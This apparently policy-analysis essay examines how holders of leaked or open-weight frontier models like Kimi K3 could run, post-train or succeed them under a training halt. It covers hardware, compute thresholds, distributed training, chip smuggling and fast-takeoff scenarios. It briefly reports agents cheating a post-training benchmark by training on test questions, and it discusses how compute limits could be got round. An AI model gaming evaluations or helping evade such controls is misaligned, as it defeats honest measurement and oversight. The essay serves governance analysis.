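Kimi K3 matters most here because anyone can download it. It scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic could withdraw at any time. In March, K3's predecessor K2.5 scored only 10.3, though that test used different agent software and covered all four base models. K3's results are still uneven. The models it trained for function calling scored zero, while those it trained for health advice beat Alibaba's.

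Researchers are also publishing ways to make agents better at post-training models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised scores on the benchmark by organising an agent's search for data or its planning and record-keeping. RSI-Dojo instead generates practice tasks, so that a model can learn to do post-training with less help from the surrounding software.

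These results are for models with at most four billion weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion, 700 times as many, and training it requires coordinating many machines, which the benchmark doesn't test. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model someone else had already post-trained, though an outside holder would be free to do the latter. The results make it likely that an amateur with an agent can already add a narrow skill to a small model, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could improve a leaked frontier model that way.

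### Using the model to build a successor

A holder can also train another model on the model's outputs, which is called distillation, and nobody can cut off the supply of those outputs. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, Inkling.

A model trained only to imitate another tends to be no better than the original. To surpass the original, the holder needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding relied on models generating their own attempts and learning from whether they succeeded. Biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive real-world feedback. The holder is therefore more likely to push a leaked model past its original level in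 programming than in virology.

Finally, a holder can use copies of the model to do AI research. Chan and colleagues write that the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

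Anthropic's figure describes models working with Anthropic's code, on its chips, under its staff. A thief would have only the model, and would probably get less from it at first. The model's work might still be useful even if the gains never compounded. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid pre-training runs, which can take three months or more, by repeatedly post-training a single model, though they don't know how far this can go. An outsider who can't afford pre-training would have little choice but to try it.

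*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a leak becomes more serious once a model can do AI development autonomously, because leaked systems can keep gaining ability afterwards. Assessing a model's danger on the day it leaks would then understate the harm.

### What the file lacks

Moonshot published an unusual amount alongside K3's weights, so the release gives some idea of what someone who stole only a model's weights would lack. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the company also released a technical report, software for running the model's main operations quickly, a library for communication between chips, and tools for running agents at scale. It withheld the training datasets and described only how it had collected them, which Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says is too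 little to reproduce the model from scratch.

| Missing from a weights file | Why a holder would want it | What Moonshot supplied with K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Running a huge model efficiently on many chips | Much of it |
| Training code | Changing the weights without damaging the model | Parts of the infrastructure |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model or pre-training a successor | A description of the collection method |
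| Reinforcement-learning environments | Practice tasks with automatic checks | Tools for running agents |
| Unpublished methods | Getting more ability from the same chips | A technical report |
| Experienced staff | Working out why a training run has failed | None |

A holder of leaked weights also needs serving software, and K3 is complicated to run. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that K3's weights include 896 sub-networks, called experts, and that only 16 of them handle any given fragment of text. The software has to send each fragment to the right ones. Before the release, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) said the company was working with hosting firms and open-source software maintainers to get the technical details right. Someone with a stolen model would have to do the same work without asking anyone for help.

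A competent team can write serving software, and public tools provide much of it if the stolen model resembles published ones. Reinforcement-learning environments are probably harder to replace. Each needs a task, a place for the model to attempt it and a reliable check on the result. Moonshot used hundreds of kinds of environments. RSI-Dojo shows that researchers can produce some environments automatically, at least for post-training tasks.

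### Whether weights or algorithmic secrets matter more

Security specialists disagree about whether a developer's weights or its unpublished methods are more valuable to a thief. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how to do AI research. Weights also lose value quickly. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months, a thief gains only a short lead for a lot of effort.

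Methods keep their value longer than weights because a developer can use them in every later model. Moonshot says that K3's new architecture delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. If methods improve threefold each year, the rate cited in the MIRI draft, a rival who learned how to build that architecture would gain about ten months of progress. This would be equivalent to having 2.5 times as many data centres.

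One of Banerjee's readers objects that weights might reveal more than he allows. Depending on how the developer saved them, a thief could easily read the architecture from the file, and might also work out some of the training data. The same reader doubts Banerjee's suggestion that a thief could ask the model for its developer's secrets, because this would work only if the company had trained the model on its internal documents.

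The best argument for the value of stolen weights is that a thief can use them without understanding them. They already contain the results of all the developer's computing, data and failed experiments, whereas methods are of little use without a large computing cluster. If the model is good at AI research, it can also help the thief rediscover the methods. Clymer and colleagues warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without first assembling a talented workforce. Banerjee accepts a version of this argument. He thinks that if an unreleased model made AI research five times faster, stealing it would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

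Suppose a rival has a tenth of a leading developer's compute. Methods that make its compute 2.5 times as effective would give it the equivalent of a quarter of the developer's compute, still not enough to match the developer's current model. The weights would let it match that model immediately. For the next model, the rival would have a quarter of the developer's effective compute with the methods, or a tenth without them, unless the stolen model could speed up its research. So weights matter more than methods to a holder with few chips or little time, and less to one with plenty of both.

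A halt makes stolen weights somewhat more valuable relative to stolen secrets, because a stolen model becomes outdated more slowly when its developer has stopped making better ones. The most capable thieves may not have to choose between the two. Banerjee expects that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably also taken many of its secrets.

### Leaving abilities out before release

A developer who plans to publish a model can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. Casper and colleagues explain that this is promising because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and removing it afterwards is hard. Several groups have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats by filtering the training data, and filtered models are harder to teach harmful behaviour from a few examples. One filter needed less than 1 percent of the compute used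 in training, though it discarded many harmless documents.

Filtering appears to work best on whole fields of science or engineering. It is much less durable for general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Hacking is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and both need to program well.

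Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rare direct comparison. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that the company traced its model's growing cyber skill to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Then it tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts.

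The drop from 90.5 to 81 percent doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but the released version still had about five sixths of the improvement since K3. General programming skill may account for most of what remained. Or the K3 base may have already learned a good deal about security in pre-training, before Moonshot applied its filter. Moonshot's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

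Moonshot compared the model before and after filtering but did not try to retrain the filtered version, so there is no measure of how hard it would be to restore the missing ability. If K3.1 Pro's base model did learn about security in pre-training, K3.1 Pro is probably easier to retrain than the models that resisted retraining in the biology studies. A holder would still need suitable practice tasks and enough chips to train a model of about three trillion weights.

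Few people would need to do this. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so somebody who wants a better hacking model can get back half of what Moonshot removed by downloading DeepSeek's model instead. One company's filtering makes little difference to what is available unless the developers of comparable open models filter too.

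Filtering also does little about theft. A closed company that sells AI to security teams has a reason to keep hacking ability in its model and control who can use it, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model with that ability intact.

### Three kinds of holder

A state laboratory with an AI programme could use leaked weights in all of these ways. It would already have experienced staff, its own training code and perhaps models of similar design, and its intelligence service could try to steal the developer's data and methods too. Such a laboratory could almost certainly develop the model further. The remaining doubts are whether it would have enough chips and how long the work would take.

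A well-funded company comes close when the weights are legally available. Moonshot is such a company, and the step from K3 to K3.1 Pro suggests what a team of that quality could do in three months with a base it knew well. Stolen weights would be harder to use commercially. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase and then check whether a competitor's product responds to it. He also doubts that a thief could undercut the original developer on price. A company might still use a stolen model internally to generate training data or speed up its research, and customers and investigators would be less likely to notice.

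A small group that can get the hardware to run a frozen copy can use it without refusals. A small group can also train a smaller model for a narrow purpose. This may be enough for serious crime, but building a successor to a frontier model is much harder, and such a group lacks the data, environments, experience and chips to do it. Clymer and colleagues describe a threshold at which AI agents could rapidly reach catastrophic abilities with little compute and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, but they think this threshold may never be crossed.

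The benchmark results suggest that small groups can't yet rely on agents to match professional teams, since agents still fall short of those teams even on tiny models. But the best agent went from 45 percent of the official score in March to 81 percent in November, though the November result was on one base model instead of four. A small group benefits from that progress whenever someone releases a better open-weight model, even if the group has learned nothing itself.

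## How much hardware it takes to run and improve a leaked model

Someone who has leaked weights and knows how to use them still needs chips. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. A halt on training works partly because 10,000 chips are hard to hide, but the few needed to run a leaked model are easy to hide. Running a finished model also breaks no limit on training, however dangerous the model is.

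### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

To answer at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to the chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot trained it to work with weights of four bits, or half a byte, each, so they take up 1.4 terabytes. Ten Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have 1,410 gigabytes in total, which would be just enough to hold K3.

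The released file is about 160 gigabytes larger because Moonshot AI kept some parts of the model, such as the attention layers and the image encoder, in a more precise format. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists the file at 1.56 terabytes, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured 1,560.94 gigabytes after downloading it. It takes twelve H200s to hold the file, which leaves 131 gigabytes for working memory, where the system stores information the model needs about the requests it is handling.

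Operators normally use whole servers of eight chips, so they end up with more than the minimum. The table shows how several arrangements compare.

| Chips | Total memory (GB) | Left after K3's weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1,536 | 25 short |
| 12 H200s | 1,692 | 131 |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 | 695 |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 | 743 |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 | 999 |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 | 1,511 |

People have run Moonshot AI's K3 model on most of these. One recipe for serving it lists 16 H200s as a working configuration. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, recommends eight B300s and sets a minimum of 16 for the B200. The developers didn't include H100s in their recommended hardware, but Hyperstack got the model running on 32 of them. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips, but that advice is for a company serving many customers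 at low cost, and a thief doesn't need to follow it.

A small company or a successful criminal gang could afford to rent the hardware. In mid-November 2026, the cloud provider Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s and $70.40 for 32 H100s, while Hyperstack charged $64 for 32 H100s. *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives much lower rates of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour per chip, or $18 to $24 for eight. At these rates, running one copy around the clock for a year would cost between about $160,000 and $620,000.

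### K3 and the draft agreement's cluster limit

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Scher and colleagues cap the memory of such a cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. For K3, the memory cap matters more than the speed limit. An H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100 but has much more memory, so 16 H200s would stay within the speed limit but exceed the memory cap by almost 1,000 gigabytes.

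K3 is therefore slightly too big for a cluster under the draft's limit. Its file averages about 4.5 bits per weight. Compressing it to 3.6 would bring the weights under the limit, with a little room for working memory, but might reduce the model's quality. Someone could also keep part of the model in a server's ordinary memory, which doesn't count toward the limit, but the model would then answer much more slowly.

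K3's predecessors fit without any such tricks. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* explains how to run K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on eight H200s with a combined 1,128 gigabytes of memory, a cluster within both limits. H200s also run this family of models at a reasonable speed, handling 949 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — H200 vs MI355X*.

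The draft's memory limit is aimed at secret training, not at people who run released models, so this isn't really a flaw. But the draft can safely allow small clusters only while the models that fit on them are harmless. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model, if someone released one, could run on an unmonitored cluster. As K3 shows, the best open model of the day may be too large for such a cluster, but smaller models match the scores of larger ones so quickly that this would probably delay the danger by only months.

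### How many copies a cluster can run

At 16 H200s per copy, 1,000 chips could run 62 copies of K3 and 10,000 could run 625. Fitting each copy onto 12 chips would raise those totals to 83 and 833 but leave each copy very little working memory.

Counting copies understates the work they can do, because one copy can handle many requests at once. Much of the time spent producing each token goes to reading the weights from memory, and a single read can serve dozens of requests. The cloud company Lambda tested a copy on 16 B200s with 32 simultaneous requests, and it produced about 9.3 tokens a second for each. If every copy did the same, 1,000 chips would sustain about 2,000 simultaneous sessions and 10,000 chips about 20,000. Each session would generate some 800,000 tokens a day, the length of several novels, although much of that would be K3's reasoning rather than its answers.

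These figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. H200s currently do much worse with K3 than Lambda's B200s. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* has the H200 at 70 tokens per second per chip with about one session running, compared with 11,814 for the GB300, a B300-generation chip sold in racks of 72. (Those totals include text that the model reads, much of it already in working memory, so they can't be compared directly with Lambda's.)

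Most of that gap is due to software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that the H200's generation needs specially tuned code for K3, which nobody has written because Nvidia and the vLLM developers have focused on newer chips. A state laboratory with a warehouse of older chips would have a strong reason to write that code, while a small group would probably wait for someone else to publish it.

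With newer chips and good software, an operator could do much better than Lambda's test suggests. The vLLM developers got 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GB300s, and 370 after adding a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for K3 to check. They also published the helper model.

### Training a new model or post-training an old one

A common rule of thumb is that running a model takes two operations per token for each weight in use, and training it takes six. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token. If its developers trained it on 20 trillion tokens, an assumed but plausible amount for a model of this size, the training run took about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twelve times the draft agreement's strict threshold of 10²⁴.

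The table compares a run of that size with three other jobs, measured in chip-hours on chips as fast as the H100. The figure for the K3-sized run assumes 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second, the same optimistic rate as in the earlier table of the draft's limits. The two DeepSeek figures are the company's own and cover only the final runs, not failed experiments. The last row uses Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 chips and assumes they run for three months.

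| Job | Chip-hours | On 16 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 147,000 | 1 year | 6 days | 15 hours |
| Training DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 2.8 million | 20 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| A K3-sized run on 20 trillion tokens | 3.5 million | 25 years | 5 months | 2 weeks |
| 100,000 chips for three months | 216 million | 1,500 years | 25 years | 2.5 years |

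Sixteen chips can run K3 indefinitely but would need decades to train a similar model. A halt on training relies on this gap. The gap is much narrower for someone with 1,000 chips, who could in principle train a K3-sized model in five months. In practice it would probably take longer, because chips often run at half the assumed rate or less, and an inexperienced team would lose more time to failed runs.

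A Korean developer far from the frontier built a model with roughly that much hardware. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan for about 70 days of training on 512 B200s, which have about the computing speed of 1,200 H100s. Depending on how efficiently the chips ran, that amounts to about three to seven times the draft's strict threshold. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a hidden site of about that size. The same threshold would also forbid repeating the training run for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate at 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

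Leaked weights save the most computing when someone wants to post-train a model. DeepSeek made R1, its first widely noticed reasoning model, by post-training V3, using about 5 percent as many chip-hours as V3's original training. Someone who already had V3's weights could have skipped that original training. The draft's separate post-training limit of 10²³ operations would probably have forbidden the R1 run, but a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a run of that size in a week, before many inspectors would have noticed.

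That share has been rising, so R1 may be a poor guide to what it now takes to improve a frontier model. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's reinforcement learning as being on the scale of pre-training. If other developers have followed, a thief who steals a base model still has to do a great deal of computing that a thief who steals a finished model can skip.

Memory also limits small holders, and they can't get around this by training for longer. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must also store a precise copy of the weight, the latest correction to it and a running record of past corrections. For K3 that comes to 45 terabytes, or roughly 320 H200s. Another method freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes only somewhat more memory than running the model. A group with a few dozen chips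 could use it to remove refusals or teach K3 a narrow skill, but it would be a poor substitute for the kind of large-scale reinforcement learning that Moonshot used on K3.

### How a training threshold erodes

All of these figures fall over time as researchers find better methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, a training run that takes C₀ operations today will take C₀/*k*ᵗ after *t* years. The time until it needs only C₁ operations is then

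*t* = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln(*k*).

Barnett reports published estimates of *k* ranging from 3 to 60. The table shows how large a difference this makes in practice for three drops in compute.

| Fall in compute | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5-fold (a K3-sized run gets under the 10²⁴ threshold) | 2.3 years | 1.1 years | 7 months |
| 25-fold (16 H100s could do it in a year) | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 9 months |
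| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

A government that believed *k* was 3 could set a threshold and review it every year or two, but if *k* were 60, that threshold might be useless before the treaty's first annual meeting.

The estimates differ so much largely because they measure different things. The low one comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of how well language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted the next word in standard texts. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a slightly less than threefold fall per year. Their margin of error, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to an annual fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. Predicting words is a good measure of pre-training, but it misses nearly everything developers now do afterwards.

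The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, who in 2025 examined how much less compute later models needed to match the benchmark scores of earlier ones. It includes gains from post-training, better data and distillation as well as better architecture. It also includes effects that aren't really gains in training efficiency. Developers who know which benchmarks matter can train for them, and a reasoning model may match an older model's score partly by generating longer reasoning, which shifts compute from training to inference. Matching an ability that another developer has already demonstrated is also easier than reaching it first, especially if the stronger model is available to learn from.

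Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from K2 to K3, which came out a year later. That annual gain is near the bottom of the range. The figure includes improvements in architecture, training methods and data, and Moonshot has an interest in reporting a large number, so it is hard to argue that its pre-training improved much faster than threefold a year.

The right estimate depends on whether an outsider already has the weights. Scher's approach suits an outsider who doesn't have them and wants to match today's frontier, even if 60 is too high. An outsider with leaked weights has already matched the frontier and wants to go past it. There is no stronger model for them to distill from, so the relevant rate is probably much closer to 3 than to 60. It may still be well above 3, given how much of the recent progress has come from post-training.

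#### Whether a halt would slow the erosion

The figures in the table are based on research continuing as before, which a halt would presumably change. New methods come from running many experiments, often large ones, and the companies with the most chips and researchers would be obeying the halt. Outsiders also learn from what those companies publish. Barnett notes that frontier companies still publish research on efficient training across scattered sites, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

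Under the formula, halving ln(*k*) doubles every time in the table. So if compliant developers are responsible for half of all progress, measured on this logarithmic scale, and they stop completely while outsiders continue, a thousandfold fall would take 12.6 years at the low estimate and 3.4 years at the high one.

Several things could make the slowdown smaller than that. A halt that limits training but not research gives compliant developers a strong incentive to get more out of the compute they are still allowed, so they might make efficiency their main project. Some of their staff could move to countries outside the agreement. Methods that the leading companies have already developed and kept secret could also continue to leak for years after all new work had stopped.

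Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He points out that such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Inspectors can't interview an outside holder with 625 copies of a capable model the way they can interview a known group of human researchers. The central question about a fast takeoff outside a halt is whether those copies could raise *k* by themselves.

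### Spreading a training run over small sites

A training threshold is easiest to enforce when the run has to happen in one place. Traditionally it does, because the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights after every step. Suppose two sites share a connection of 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which the draft agreement treats them as one cluster. Sending a file the size of K3's would take a little over eight minutes. A large run can have 100,000 steps, so if the sites sent that much data after every step, they would spend more than a year and a half waiting for it.

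Newer methods let each site take many steps alone before combining results. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers found that eight groups of chips could communicate 500 times less often and still train a small language model about as well. With one exchange every 500 steps, the waiting time in the example falls to 28 hours. (Real updates can be larger or smaller than K3's file, depending on how much the sites compress them.)

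People have since trained much bigger models this way. Barnett cites a 2026 paper by Lidin and colleagues, who trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using groups of chips connected over the ordinary internet. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that took nearly 5 × 10²³ operations, which is about half the draft's strict threshold and around 50 times the level at which a developer would have to report the run. But it is only about a twenty-sixth of a K3-sized run, and the participants weren't trying to hide.

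In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry that sites with around 5,000 chips could join up for a large training run. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, which is Barnett's upper estimate. Scher and Thiergart argue that a developer who wanted to break a ban would probably choose highly distributed training because it is harder to detect, so governments should track chips instead of searching for secret data centres.

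In the extreme case, someone might use clusters that are each too small for the draft to cover. In theory, 25 clusters of 16 H100s could do a K3-sized run in a year, and the chips would cost about $12.5 million at 2025 prices. The draft's memory limit is a serious obstacle, however. At 16 bytes per weight, a cluster with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model of at most 80 billion weights, a thirty-fifth of K3's size. To train anything larger, the clusters would have to split each copy of the model between them and exchange data constantly instead of once every few hundred steps.

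The memory limit works as Scher and colleagues intended, at least with today's methods. The 72-billion-weight model would have only just fitted under it. If efficiency keeps improving, in a few years a model of that size will be able to do what K3 does now, and the limit will have to come down.

Outside holders may also need distributed training less than people who worry about it assume. In reinforcement learning, separate sites can run the practice tasks independently, sending back only the model's attempts and periodically receiving new weights. Reinforcement learning therefore suits a group with a leaked model and scattered chips much better than pre-training does.

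### Smuggled and untracked chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips are missing from official records. The best-known estimate comes from Grunewald and Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the central figure. The range is wide because the evidence is weak, consisting mostly of court cases, press investigations and sellers' claims. The market has since grown and the rules have changed, so the figure for 2026 could be quite different.

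Even 10,000 smuggled chips, the low end of the range, could run about 310 copies of K3 at 32 chips each if they were all H100s, and 140,000 could run more than 4,000. The chips would not need to be in the same building or have the same owner. Scattered chips are much less useful for training, because someone would first have to gather or connect them.

Barnett lists other ways chips could escape tracking. A government that expects a ban might stockpile chips. Military data centres may hold large numbers of chips that their owners refuse to declare, and an honest government could struggle to prove to a rival that it has no hidden ones. Legal sales can also make chips hard to track, since those sold to many small buyers are harder to find later than those in a few enormous data centres. He thinks wide proliferation may be irreversible in practice. Unlike weights, however, chips wear out and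 fall behind newer ones.

### Who would hold compute outside a halt

Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, and most of it is in the United States. In a 2025 survey of large AI clusters, Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their data and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because the survey covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and China has reasons not to disclose its clusters.

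A halt that covered only American companies would therefore reach most of the compute but leave China, the second-largest holder, free to continue. Chinese developers would have far more compute than they need to run K3 or any stolen American model, and enough to train new models, as Moonshot and DeepSeek already do. If China joined, the largest remaining holders would include the Gulf states, Japan and the members of the European Union. Most have close ties to the United States or China and buy chips that the United States can refuse to sell them.

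Shares can be misleading, though, because what an outsider can do depends on the number of chips. The research group Epoch AI put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, so 1 percent is more than 150,000. Bringing 99 percent of the world's AI compute under inspection would be a major diplomatic achievement, but if one owner had all of the remaining 1 percent, they could still run more than 9,000 copies of K3 or complete a K3-sized training run in about a day.

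The last 1 percent of chips would almost certainly be spread over many owners, such as universities, small companies, smugglers' customers and a few uncooperative governments, most of them with no interest in building a frontier model. Barnett thinks a small number of states that refuse to comply might be managed through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. For a halt, the number of chips held by the largest hostile or careless owner matters more than the total outside the halt. An owner with 16 chips can run a leaked model, one with 1,000 can do serious post-training on it, and one with 10,000 can train a successor of the same size every few weeks, if they have the data and the people.

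## Whether developers outside the halt could reach a fast takeoff

The last premise of the argument from leaked weights is that outsiders would reach dangerous ability before the halt has achieved its purpose. Unless they have stolen the best model, they first have to catch up with the developers who stopped. Then they have to go further, with nobody ahead of them to learn from. A fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it within months, would require this further progress to be very quick. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think AI would do the research.

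### Catching up with a stopped frontier

Suppose outsiders are *g* months behind when the halt begins, meaning their best model matches what the frontier developers had *g* months earlier. If they advance at a fraction *s* of the frontier's old pace, they catch up after *g*/*s* months. After *t* months they are *s*·*t* − *g* months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. The table shows the results for outsiders who start three months behind and for a thief who starts level with the frontier.

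| Pace (*s*) | Months to draw level from 3 behind | Lead after 2 years, from 3 behind | Lead after 2 years, starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 21 months | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 12 | 3 months | 6 months |

In every row, stealing the frontier model gives outsiders three months of progress, but this saves more time the slower they work. It saves three months for outsiders working at full pace and a year for those working at a quarter of that pace.

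The current lag matters in a halt of a year or two, like the one Amodei has in mind, but the outcome of a halt lasting decades depends almost entirely on *s*. After 20 years at a quarter of the old pace, outsiders who began three months behind would be 57 months ahead, and the thief 60 months ahead.

### How far behind the outsiders are now

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated this from an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

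K3.1 Pro's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It then grew by a day each day, as any open model's lag does until a better open model replaces it. Measuring the lag on release day therefore makes the open developers look closer than they are for most of the year.

Epoch AI's October figure for the lag is about twice Raschka's, but it covers only hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on an index of cybersecurity tests. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May.

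A single model's estimated lag can depend on which tests are used. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the original Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis' main index and 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well. Epoch AI's index adjusts for each test's difficulty, and K3 did poorly on a very hard set of mathematics problems, where it still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

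Developers can also train for tests they can see, so private tests are probably a better guide than public ones to whether outsiders are about to overtake a halted frontier. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the test data was public and by eight to ten months where it was private.

These comparisons exclude models that companies have not released. If the halted developers' best internal models are two months ahead of what they sell, outsiders who appear three months behind are actually five months behind. At half the halted developers' earlier pace, they would need ten months to catch up.

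Even a perfect measure of this kind would show only when the frontier was where the outsiders are now. The question for a halt is how long they will take to reach the current frontier. scaling01 estimated this too, using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, as the target. On past trends, Moonshot would match it around December 23, 2026, more than eight months after its release.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro seems to have reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview about seven weeks ahead of the projection. scaling01 rated Claude Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview, and by early November K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. This comparison assumes that the two indexes agree about these models, which they may not.

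### Whether followers slow down without a leader

The same trend lines give a rough value for *s* while the race is still on. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models had been improving by 25 points a year, Z.ai's by 16.2, OpenAI's by 14.3 and Moonshot's by 13.8. Compared with Anthropic, *s* is 0.65 for Z.ai and 0.55 for Moonshot. Compared with OpenAI, Moonshot is nearly as fast and Z.ai is faster. (Anthropic's pace drops to 18.1 without Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to convert from another scale.)

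Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on the index. At Moonshot's pace, gaining 8 points takes seven months.

But Moonshot and Z.ai set that pace while following more advanced developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close to them. They can find new methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. Only finding new methods faster could take them past the leaders, and Epoch AI thinks they have no advantage there. Testing a new method often takes a lot of compute, and the biggest advances, such as the transformer and reasoning models, mostly came from companies that had plenty.

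Developers can clearly copy others' advances, however. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less training compute. They benefited partly from knowing that such a model could be built. Training on a stronger model's outputs probably also reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though Epoch AI describes the evidence as patchy.

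Under a halt, outsiders would eventually have nothing more advanced to copy or distill. If the halt covers only training, the compliant developers may keep selling access to their existing models, and outsiders can distill those until they catch up. So *s* should stay fairly high until then and fall afterward.

If outsiders began four months behind the halted developers and moved at 0.6 of the pace before the halt, they would draw level after nearly seven months. At that pace they would be about ten months ahead at the end of two years, but only three and a half months ahead if their pace fell to 0.2 once they had nobody to follow. A thief who starts with the frontier model has no catching up to do, so would have to work at the lower pace from the beginning.

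It is much harder to say how far *s* would fall. Anthropic says Chinese companies have world-class talent but too little compute, and that they stay close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models. If so, they would slow down a great deal. But Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them.

Z.ai's record gives a rough check on how much progress depends on compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai (then usually called Zhipu) and another Chinese company, MiniMax, combined, yet Z.ai's models improved at 0.65 times Anthropic's rate. If progress were proportional to compute, Z.ai should have managed less than 0.1 times Anthropic's rate. If progress rose with the square root of compute, a case of steeply diminishing returns, the figure should have been about 0.3. Either copying explains half or more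 of Z.ai's pace, or compute matters less than most people in this debate think. A halt would be the first real test of which is true, but by then it would be late to learn that compute matters little.

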